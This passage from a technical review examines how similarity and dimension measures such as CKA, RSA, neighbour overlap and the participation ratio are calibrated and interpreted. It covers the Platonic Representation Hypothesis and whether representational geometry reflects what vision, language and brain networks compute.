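
A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a raw score of 0.35 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.32, so the pair with the much lower raw score is further above chance. Shuffling preserves each representation's width, spectrum and outliers. The method works for any score with a known maximum.

A maximum over layers is calibrated by shuffling the inputs of one model, applying the same shuffle to all its layers, scoring every pair of layers and recording the highest score. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a distribution of chance maxima, and a threshold taken from that distribution replaces $\tau$. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between them. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would inflate the result again, because the maximum selects the highest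 of many scores.

If the representations are unrelated, a calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they include several frames from one video, for example, they are not interchangeable, and the shuffling has to keep those frames together.

### The Platonic hypothesis, tested again

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They ran vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and language models on the images' captions, and found that better language models tended to be more similar to the vision models.

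Gröger and colleagues repeated this with all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each score, they took the maximum over layers and measured its correlation with the language models' ranking by performance.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
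| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They found the same contrast between video and language models, though neighbour overlap rose clearly only with the larger video models. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are near each other.

The paper presents its hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. The new hypothesis is weaker because two representations with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't true. The paper doesn't deny that vision and language models have some global similarity, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both global and neighbourhood measures. The rise in global similarity with capability did mostly disappear, but the paper leaves open whether it would appear in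 larger models or other settings.

The result is also less damaging to the original evidence than it might seem, because Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap, which calibration hardly changed. They did so because they had found only a weak trend with CKA, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave*.

### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues come closest to defending global convergence. They argue that calibrating a maximum can itself remove a trend. The observed maximum comes from the best-matching layers, but the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest baseline, which may be different.

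Suppose a small model's best match is 0.30 and its highest baseline is 0.05, so its calibrated score is about 0.26. A larger model has a better match, 0.40, but a baseline of 0.25 at a different layer lowers its calibrated score to 0.20. The larger model now looks less similar, even if the baseline at its best-matching layer is still 0.05.

Shi and colleagues report such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 language models, where calibration changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from each model's features without comparing models. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

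This seems right. The calibrated maximum is a valid test of whether two models match anywhere, but a poor measure of whether larger models match better. Debiased CKA should avoid the problem because its baseline is zero for every pair of layers, yet its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 in the re-test. Calibration should subtract only a small, nearly constant amount from a debiased score, so that drop needs an explanation before it is treated as evidence against global convergence.

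### Local, global or merely coarse

The claim that only local structure converges is also in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways: neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ points with the least total length. Counting the links that two models' trees share gives a global measure that ignores exact distances. After the same calibration, this overlap still generally rose with capability.

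However, every such tree contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links in their vision and language models. They found the remaining shared links more often than chance would predict, but did not establish a trend with model size. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures local agreement.

You et al. also required the distances along shared links to match, and the trend flattened as they made this requirement stricter. At the strictest setting, a mismatch of 0.1% reduces a link's weight to almost nothing, so a flat trend there is unsurprising. Gröger et al.'s evidence that local distances disagree is weaker still. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs and found no significant alignment for most models. But its raw scores were near 1 for every pair of models, which suggests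 that almost no two inputs were close enough to count, so each input was being compared mainly with itself.

Koepke and colleagues object that the surviving agreement isn't really local. With 1,024 inputs, ten neighbours are about 1% of the data, and in a collection this small an image's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it. They searched for neighbours in larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With $k=10$, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when they instead set $k$ to 1% of the collection. Pairs of models of the same modality also kept their agreement as the collection grew.

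An overlap of 0.008 is far above the chance level of less than one in a million, so the agreement is real, but more than 99% of the ten closest neighbours differ. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to scale, because the ten closest neighbours among millions lie much closer than the ten closest among a thousand. This fits Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that images and text share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also found that agreement rose less with language-model capability in the larger collection and levelled off among recent models. The evidence therefore supports shared coarse neighbourhoods better than convergence on one detailed representation of reality.

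### Too few units

Measuring too few inputs makes CKA too high, but recording too few units makes it too low. This matters most for brain recordings. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA corrects only the first error. If researchers record $q_a$ and $q_b$ units from two populations with participation ratios $\mathrm{PR}_a$ and $\mathrm{PR}_b$, the expected score is approximately

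$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_a-1}{q_a}\right)\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_b-1}{q_b}\right)}}.$$

With participation ratios of 300 and 200 units from each, two perfectly aligned populations score only 0.40. Showing more images doesn't help.

A new estimator of similarity corrects for both inputs and units. In a test on two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey, where the true similarity should be 1, it gave values close to 1 even with few electrodes, while older estimators gave values that were far too low. Between two monkeys, it gave about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex, a late one. Image classifiers also match the late area less well than the early one, but they match both about equally relative to the similarity between the monkeys.

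Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, attribute the underestimate to errors in the principal directions. With few neurons, only the strongest directions stay close to the true ones, and the rest mix together. Their correction estimates the population's eigenvalues, assuming they follow a power law, and then infers how much the true directions overlap. It can recover only the leading directions, and it requires the power-law assumption to be roughly correct.

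Whether two networks count as having nothing in common also depends on whether we consider a sample or the whole population. Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to two unrelated random networks, found a calibrated CKA of zero, and concluded that the networks had no systematic alignment. But Chun and colleagues use two random linear populations as an example of perfect alignment, because a large enough random layer preserves the distances between its inputs. The formula reconciles the two results if the inputs have many more dimensions than the layers have units. With 10,000 equally variable input dimensions and 100 units per layer, the expected score is 0.01 even though the true CKA is 1. With enough units, the same two untrained networks would score well above a shuffled baseline, so beating that baseline doesn't show that two models have learned anything in common.

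## Whether geometry tracks what a network computes

A similarity score above its chance baseline shows only that two networks arrange the same inputs similarly. Researchers often also treat a high score as evidence that the networks compute in the same way. That inference can fail because networks can produce the same outputs with different geometry, or share the same geometry and still work differently. The remaining questions are how much trained networks differ in these ways and what evidence would reveal the differences.

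### One function, many geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every hidden geometry that a two-layer linear network can use to solve a task. The network turns an input $x$ into a hidden activation $W_1x$ and an output $W_2W_1x$. As in the section on coordinates, the second layer can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden activations, so the outputs stay the same.

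Suppose the task is to copy the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If both weight matrices are the identity, the hidden activations form the same square. If $W_1$ triples the first coordinate and $W_2$ divides it by three, the hidden activations form the stretched square from the section on similarity scores, which has a CKA of 0.78 with the original.

A wider hidden layer allows more freedom, because it can also carry information the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels it. Braun and colleagues found a network that placed items correctly in a hierarchy of categories while its hidden activations for those items formed the shape of an elephant.

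They then looked for a requirement that would fix the geometry. Accuracy on new data doesn't fix it, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Noise in the weights does. If every weight in the copying network receives independent noise of the same variance, the expected squared error is, apart from a constant, proportional to

$$\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2.$$

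This sum is 4 for the square and 11.1 for the stretched square. Rotating the square keeps the sum at 4, but any change to its geometry raises it. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that the networks least sensitive to weight noise on a given task all have the same table of dot products between their representations of the inputs, so they share one geometry up to rotation and reflection.

This may help explain why trained networks often look alike. Training tends to favour small weights, either through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of gradient descent, and small weights also limit the damage from noise. If that is the reason, a high similarity score reflects this shared bias towards small weights as well as a shared function.

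Similarity scores can mislead when nothing favors one solution to a task over another. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among solutions to one task, RSA scores between them fluctuated unpredictably. The accuracy of a linear regression predicting one network's hidden layer from another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

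Nonlinear networks' activations can also change without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues took a trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units and altered its activations for 1,024 handwritten digits until the activations together looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training image. This took a deliberate search, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

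### Features with the same role but different variance

Ordinary training can produce a milder mismatch, in which two features matter equally to the output but take up very different shares of the representation's variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had one output for an easy feature, the value of a single input, and another for a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new data.

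*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that outputs both an easy feature and a hard one. The two features play the same role in the last layer before the output, where a single linear step turns each into an answer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. The first two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

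An imbalance like this can dominate a similarity score. Suppose a network computes an easy feature and a hard one, which are uncorrelated, and the easy feature has ten times the variance. The network's CKA is 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature, but 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. By this measure, networks trained only on hard features were also more similar to networks trained on easy features than to others trained on the same hard features.

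The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. It narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first. It also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with different intermediate steps. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its four inputs.

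The bias toward easier features isn't universal. Among image classifiers, colour was the easier feature for both ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets. The ordinary networks represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets favoured shape. When the small networks were trained with both dropout (randomly silencing units) and the Adam optimiser, they could end up slightly favouring the hard feature.

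To check whether the low-variance feature affected the network's answers, the researchers took the difference between the activation patterns with and without each feature and added multiples of it to the activations. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations.

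Variance does affect what a network learns next. New classifiers trained on these representations, with labels that both features predicted equally well, relied more on the easy feature when the features were highly predictive. A feature's share of the variance may therefore be a better guide to later learning than to what the network already computes.

### The same distances from different units

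Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tried to keep similarity scores fixed while changing how a network's computation is divided among its units. They trained 20 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits in the ordinary way, and 20 with an extra loss that made the response patterns of units more similar if they responded most strongly to the same digit. To measure the effect, they treated each unit as a point, with its responses to the inputs as coordinates. They then compared the networks' clouds of points using Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which is high when the distances within one cloud match those within the other.

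| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first four rows show similarity to the ordinary baseline. RSA, CKA and Procrustes didn't distinguish the two groups, but comparing units did.

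This follows partly from the definitions, because the first three scores ignore rotations. Suppose two units respond to one digit with (1, 0) and to another with (0, 1), so that each unit responds to only one digit. Rotating these activations by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both digits, but the distance between the digits is the same. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that these scores were not designed to establish that two networks use the same circuits.

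The evidence that the missed difference affects behaviour is weaker. The gap in accuracy on blurred digits was statistically significant only when averaged over three levels of blur. The ordinary networks were also slightly more accurate on clear images, at 98.6% against 98.3%, so the groups behaved differently even without blur. The extra loss changed how selective the units were, how they connected and how they clustered, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The scores weren't completely insensitive either, since RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94 when the extra loss was five times stronger.

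### The same activations with different updates

Two tasks can share every activation and still push a network's weights in unrelated directions. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves that no score computed from activations alone can detect this in general. Let $a$ be the activation entering the output layer and $e$ the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The gradient for the output weights is $ea^{\top}$, so the dot product of the gradients from two examples is

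$$(a^{\top}a')(e^{\top}e').$$

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat or dog in one task and as indoor or outdoor in another, with two separate output units for each task. If it gives both answers equal probability in each task, the errors for one photograph might be (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in the first task and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) in the second. Their dot product is zero, so the updates are perpendicular, although the activations are identical and their CKA is 1. Comparing the first task with itself also gives a CKA of 1, but the updates then match, so CKA can't determine how well the updates align.

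The theorem covers only the output layer, and it is unsurprising because activations contain no labels. Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is always uninformative about training. Across pairs of tasks in an image transformer, CKA correlated at 0.43 with the alignment of updates.

The blind spot matters when choosing data to fine-tune a language model. If the prompt is fixed, the activations are the same whichever word stands for each label. In Sweeney's experiment with this kind of task, a method based on activations picked the best source 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a compressed record of both activations and errors picked it 66.7% of the time. When the tasks differed in more natural ways, methods based only on activations were competitive.

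### What a linear decoder can read

Similarity scores do have a functional meaning, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, express in terms of decoding. Choose a target $z$ with one number per input, such as the brightness of each photograph. Fit a linear readout of each representation to the target, with a penalty on large weights, and compare the two sets of predictions. For centred representations $X$ and $Y$, the version that corresponds to CKA has predictions proportional to $XX^{\top}z$ and $YY^{\top}z$. If the entries of $z$ are random and uncorrelated with variance 1, the average dot product of the predictions is proportional to

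$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^{\top}XX^{\top}YY^{\top}z\big]=\mathrm{tr}\big(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}\big)=\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the numerator of CKA. Scaling the result so that each representation agrees perfectly with itself gives CKA. Penalising large predictions instead of large weights gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

A high CKA therefore means that linear readouts of the two representations agree on average over random targets. A network's actual task is one particular target, on which the readouts can disagree completely. In the example with a CKA of 0.995, the network that represents only the easy feature can't predict the hard feature at all. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best target, the worst target and a target chosen in advance. The formula for a chosen target seems the most useful when the task is known.

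They also show that suitably scaled representations with a small Procrustes distance between them must have similar readouts on average. The converse guarantee, from similar readouts to a small Procrustes distance, is weaker, as is the one Yamins and Nayebi proved from CKA to Procrustes distance.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity by information instead of distances. They count two representations as similar if each contains everything the other does about the input. Such representations are equally able to support any task that depends only on the input. But two representations that support one task equally well may not be similar, because they can discard different details that the task doesn't need.

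One practical test is stitching, in which researchers train a map from one network's layer into the later layers of another. Stitching has to work in both directions, because a network can always compute a layer's output from its input but often can't recover the input from the output. The result also depends on how powerful the map is, since a flexible map can use information that a linear one can't.

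These results are compatible with Sweeney's theorem. Identical activations can support the same tasks, given a readout trained for each task, but the updates needed to train those readouts can still be perpendicular.

### What each kind of evidence supports

If geometry correlates with behaviour across networks, researchers can use it to predict how similar networks will behave. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, for example, used geometry to predict transfer to new classes. Such predictions can be useful even if the geometry doesn't cause the behaviour, but they may fail when the architecture or training changes.

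Successful decoding shows only that information is available, and failed decoding is also hard to interpret. As a network in Braun and colleagues' experiments drifted among solutions to a task, a decoder trained on its original activations soon stopped working, although the network still solved the task. Lampinen and colleagues give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is systematic, but a simple decoder couldn't recover the quantities involved. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks probably don't work this way, but it shows that unreadable activations don't in general mean a computation is absent.

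Interventions can show whether the output depends on a particular part of the geometry. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers trace a curve, but replacing only their component along one direction in layer 13 strongly affected the answer. An attention head in the next layer copies the first number's value to the second number's position, where the two values lie along nearly perpendicular directions in a plane. Moving the activation within that plane changed the answer predictably. Some neurons then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results.

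The comparison therefore relies mostly on straight directions, even though a curve is present. By contrast, the heads that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude use curves to compare the character count with the line width. A shape that one computation uses may be irrelevant to another, so researchers need to test each task separately. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition, a method that a circular arrangement of those concepts wouldn't by itself suggest.

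The clearest geometry may also appear in layers where interventions have little effect. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how activations separate numbers with different digit counts, such as 99 and 100. Changing the activations along the category direction in layers 5 and 8 shifted the model's confidence by up to 0.62, at least 44 times as much as random changes did. In layers 16 to 27, where the separation was clearest, the shift was only 0.01 to 0.06. The paper concludes that the model does the computation before the geometry becomes clearest. The information may instead have already moved to other tokens by then, which would also make changes in later layers ineffective.

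The conclusion an intervention supports depends on what it changed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that steering along a fitted curve produced more natural outputs than steering along a straight line. This shows that the path matters for steering, but not that the model itself computes by moving along the curve. Researchers tend to intervene on directions they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering, so they can miss the low-variance features that those methods miss. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, so one of several causes may look like the only one.

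*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) proposes an audit that classifies claims about a model's geometry by whether the model uses the geometry, the geometry is only present, or the claim is unsupported. In test cases with planted answers, the audit gave the right verdict in all nine runs. In seven other training runs, it found that the model used the geometry in two, that the geometry was only present in one, and that the claim was unsupported in three. One run was left undetermined. In the two runs where the model used the geometry, the audit showed that changing the geometry changed the output, but not which geometric object was responsible.

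## Can one number summarise a representation?

Papers often condense the geometry of a layer into one number and then rank layers or models by it. Representations differ in several ways at once, so a single ranking can't capture all the differences. Whether this matters depends on what someone uses the number for.

### What a single number leaves out

If two properties of a representation can vary independently, such as its effective dimension and its intrinsic dimension, any single number that depends continuously on both must give the same value to some representations that differ. With the two properties as the axes of a plane, the number rises from its lowest value to its highest and falls back again around any closed loop, so it takes every value in between at least twice. A discontinuous formula can avoid such ties, for instance by interleaving the digits of 2.9 and 1.4 to get 21.94,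 but a ranking by that number would mean very little.

Two measures of dimension can also rank the same pair of representations in opposite orders, so a single number can match at most one of the two rankings. The circle from the introduction has a participation ratio of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. A filled ellipse three times as long as it is wide has a participation ratio of 1.22 and an intrinsic dimension of 2.

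Manifold capacity, unlike the participation ratio, distinguishes the circle from the disc of radius 1.41. But it doesn't distinguish the circle from a disc of radius 1, which also differs from the circle in intrinsic dimension and has no hole. So a measure can separate one pair of different shapes but not another.

### Geometric stability

The same thing happens with trained networks. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures whether different units in a layer represent the inputs similarly. The method randomly splits the units into two halves and uses each half separately to compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs. Geometric stability is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. It is close to 1 if both halves rank the distances similarly and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

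Rotating a representation preserves every distance between whole activations but can change the stability. If each unit carries a mixture of all the principal directions, the two halves of the units have similar geometry. If we rotate the representation so that each unit carries exactly one principal direction, the halves no longer share any. In Raju's demonstration, such a rotation lowered stability from 0.903 to nearly zero. The CKA between the original and rotated versions was still 1.000, and the participation ratio can't have changed either.

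CKA can also fall sharply while stability barely changes. In synthetic data with eigenvalues falling as $1/i^2$, deleting the largest principal component reduced CKA with the original to 0.27, but reduced stability only from 0.981 to 0.955.

Raju also measured 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families. On CIFAR-10, the DINOv2 family had the highest participation ratio (99, against an average of 52) and the lowest stability, but ranked second on an estimate of how well its features transfer to new tasks. DINOv2's rank among the families therefore depends heavily on which of these measures is used.

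It's less clear that stability matters to the computation. Rotating a transformer's residual stream can leave the model's outputs unchanged, so stability there may describe only the choice of axes. Raju proposes a narrower use for stability, as a warning for analyses of only some of the units, but the evidence for this is mixed. On five of six datasets, after controlling for the transfer estimate, more stable models showed less variation in accuracy between linear probes trained on random halves of their units. But DINOv2's probes on CIFAR-10 were among the least variable, despite its low stability. Stability also had no consistent relationship with robustness to corrupted images.

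### Why both low and high dimension have predicted better networks

Several measures in earlier sections have "dimension" in their names, but some are positively linked to performance and others negatively. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found another positive link. They computed the participation ratio in 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, and used linear regression to predict responses in visual cortex from each layer. Layers with a higher ratio better predicted responses to new images, in both macaques and humans. A higher ratio also went with better learning of new categories.

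| Source | Quantity | Where measured | Outcome | Better results went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Last hidden layer, all classes together | ImageNet accuracy | Lower values |
| Yadav | Participation ratio | Last layer before the output, all classes together | ImageNet accuracy | Higher values |
| Yadav | Participation ratio | Whichever layer has the lowest ratio | ImageNet accuracy | Lower values |
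| Elmoznino and Bonner | Participation ratio | Convolutional layers, all images together | Prediction of brain responses | Higher values |
| Chou and colleagues | $D_{\text{eff}}$ | Last hidden layer, each class separately | Probe accuracy on new classes | Higher values |

The table contains no direct contradiction, because any two rows with opposite signs differ in what was measured, where it was measured, or which outcome it was compared with.

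The first two rows show conflicting results because they use different quantities. A closed curve that spreads its variance equally over ten frequencies, with a sine and a cosine for each, has a participation ratio of 20 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. A classifier can therefore have a high participation ratio and a low intrinsic dimension. Ansuini and colleagues report that linear estimates of dimension, such as those from PCA, did not reproduce their result.

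The term "rank" causes similar confusion. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) cites a theoretical result from 2022 that the rank of representations never increases from layer to layer, and notes that this conflicts with the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension. But the ordinary rank of an activation matrix can increase. Two units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ turn the inputs 1 and −1 into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which raises the rank from 1 to 2. The 2022 result must therefore concern a different kind of rank.

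Yadav's two rows use the same networks, images and accuracies, so the difference between them comes from the layer. The correlation between participation ratio and ImageNet accuracy was 0.50 in the last layer before the output and −0.51 in the layer with the lowest ratio. It therefore makes no sense to say that effective dimension rises or falls with accuracy without naming the layer.

The participation ratio also depends on whether the cloud contains one class or all of them. Suppose network A has ten classes whose means differ along nine directions, with variance 1 along each, and each class varies internally along one further direction, also with variance 1. The participation ratio is 10 for the whole cloud and 1 for each class. In network B, the means differ along a single direction with variance 9, and each class varies internally along nine other directions with variance 1 along each.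 The ratio is 3.6 for the whole cloud and 9 for each class, so network A has the higher ratio for the whole cloud and network B has the higher ratio for each class.

Training may move a classifier from something like B towards something like A. That would explain why Elmoznino and Bonner found higher dimensions in trained networks than in untrained ones, while Chou and colleagues describe untrained networks as having very high-dimensional class manifolds.

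Differences in the outcome measured explain much of the remaining conflict, because compression that helps with the original classes can hurt transfer to new ones. But some of the conflict is unresolved. Chou and colleagues cite one study in which strongly compressed classes generalised to new classes if the network had trained on enough classes and examples. They cite another in which more diverse features improved performance under distribution shift. Both studies concern generalisation beyond the training data, so a difference in outcome doesn't obviously reconcile them.

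### The case for a single number

Chou and colleagues compare geometric measures to blood pressure and cholesterol, which helped doctors predict disease before anyone understood the biology. Two patients with the same blood pressure differ in many other ways, but the reading is still useful. By this standard, it isn't a flaw for a number to give different structures the same value, because a good summary should leave out whatever doesn't affect the prediction.

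The critical dimension $N_{\text{crit}}$ also combines several properties without arbitrary weights. An average of the radius and dimension of class manifolds would depend on the weights chosen, but the definition of $N_{\text{crit}}$, which is based on separability under random projections, determines the trade-off. With utility held fixed, halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 exactly offsets a 2.5-fold increase in dimension. If two networks have the same $N_{\text{crit}}$ but different radii, their class manifolds are equally easy to separate under this definition.

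*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) offers another such formula, which predicts the error of a simple linear readout from dimension and several other geometric terms. The formula accurately predicted the error on recordings from V4 and IT, a middle and a late area of macaque visual cortex. V4 had a lower dimension than either IT or the raw pixels but an error between theirs, so dimension alone would have ranked the three incorrectly by error.

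This is a convincing defence of using a single number for a stated task. It doesn't support a general ranking of representations, because whether a higher or lower value is better can depend on the task. For $D_{\text{eff}}$, the preference reverses between separating the original classes and learning new ones.

Comparing a geometric measure to blood pressure sets a high standard. Nurses measure blood pressure by an agreed procedure and record it as two numbers. Doctors know what those numbers predict because researchers followed large numbers of patients for years. Few geometric measures have either an agreed procedure or that kind of evidence.

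### Profiles and fused scores

When there is no single task in view, we can report several measures instead of one. Perich (2026) argues in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* that many disputes over whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional arise because people use "dimensionality" to mean different things. Perich distinguishes the ambient dimension (the number of recorded neurons), the embedding dimension (the number of directions the activity occupies) and the intrinsic dimension. A sheet of paper folded into an origami crane is intrinsically two-dimensional but occupies three dimensions. Both descriptions are useful, because we need the folded shape to see the crane's wings and the flat sheet to read what is printed on it.

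Perich gives a real example from the grid cells of rats, which help the animals keep track of their location. Researchers recorded more than a hundred of these cells and found that their activity mostly occupied about six dimensions. Within those dimensions, it lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. All three numbers are correct. Position on the torus was enough to decode where the animal was, but the shape of the torus in the six-dimensional space may matter to the brain regions that read the signal.

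Even these three numbers don't give a complete description. In ordinary space, the crane and the doughnut's surface both have an intrinsic dimension of 2 and an embedding dimension of 3, though only the doughnut has a hole through it. A longer list would distinguish them, but no finite list of this kind describes every shape.

Adding measures helps only if they can give different results. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes that a recent review found well over 30 ways to compare neural systems, and that some are nearly the same. For example, RSA and CKA become equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, so reporting both in that form adds nothing. Williams thinks one metric can't be expected to capture similarity and recommends reporting several, but also criticises researchers for inventing metrics that barely differ from existing ones.

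Fusion is meant to combine several scores into one number per pair of models while keeping the information from each. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 35 vision models using seven similarity scores. For each score, they built a network in which similar models have strong links. They repeatedly updated each network using the average of the others, which strengthens links that several scores support, and then averaged the updated networks.

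They judged each score by how well it separated families of models with different architectures or training methods. Their measure, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by a typical standard deviation. The best single score, RSA, had a $d'$ of 3.95, and the fused score had 12.42. Simply averaging the seven scores brought no such improvement. The fused score also grouped self-supervised models together whatever their architecture.

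Part of the gain may come from the updating rather than from combining scores. Suppose similarities within families are 0.9 and 0.7, and those between families are 0.5 and 0.3. The gap between the averages is 0.4 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.1, so $d'$ is 4. A procedure that pulls each value halfway towards its group's average doubles $d'$ to 8 without adding information. Running the update on a single score would show how much this matters. A fused value also depends on which other models are in the collection, so it can't be carried over to another study. Wu and colleagues say that fusion doesn't replace the individual scores, which they still need to work out why two models are similar.

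### What makes two numbers comparable

A score can mislead when researchers don't check its assumptions, as Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They studied identifiability metrics, which measure how well a representation recovers the known factors behind its inputs, such as an object's size and position. The most common one, MCC, pairs each factor with a unit and averages the correlations. It gave a perfect score of 1 to a representation that kept only one of ten factors, because it counts only matched pairs. It also approached 1 when units mixed several highly correlated factors. No metric they examined had all four properties they considered necessary.

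Pure noise scored 0.83 on MCC when there were half as many units as samples, so Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of units $m$ exceeds a tenth of the number of samples $n$. That rule may be too simple, because their own estimate of the chance score, roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$, is only 0.18 for 4,096 units and 500 samples, where $m$ is far above that limit. The 0.83 probably comes from a very small sample. They also advise reporting the score of a random representation of the same size, which works whether the chance score is high or low.

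Comparing layers of one language model raises further problems. Activations usually get longer in later layers, which increases any measure that depends on scale, such as Euclidean distance. This growth also affects angles. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 to an activation of length 1, the activation turns by 45°, but an activation of length 10 turns by only about 6°. Measured by angle, later layers can therefore seem to change the activation less even when they add vectors of the same size.

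The normalisation before the output is another source of error. If activations differ only in length, they have a participation ratio of 1 before the normalisation and no variance after it. A paper that reports on "the final layer" has to state whether it measured activations before or after normalisation. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that normalisation can rescale the variance of any direction, and that dimensions should be compared only between similar architectures. The entropy valley in language models showed that the choice of token can matter just as much.

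Width limits the possible values of the participation ratio, which complicates comparisons between models and between the layers of an image network. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reduced this problem by using networks with layers as constant in width as possible. Dividing by width can make similar layers look different. A participation ratio of 48 is 6% of 768 units but 1% of 4,096, though both layers may use the same 48 directions. Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, also differ between models. The last token of a sentence might be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another, and if every token gets its own row, the two matrices won't have matching rows.

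The choice of inputs can change the number more than the choice of model. In Raju's measurements, DINOv2 had a participation ratio of 228 on CIFAR-100, 99 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on satellite images. On satellite images, it was also one of the most stable model families instead of the least stable. The number of inputs also affects the result, unless researchers correct for it, as Chun and colleagues do.

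For someone else to compare a number with their own, a paper needs to state:

- the formula or estimator, with its settings, such as the number of neighbours, and any centring or rescaling of the units
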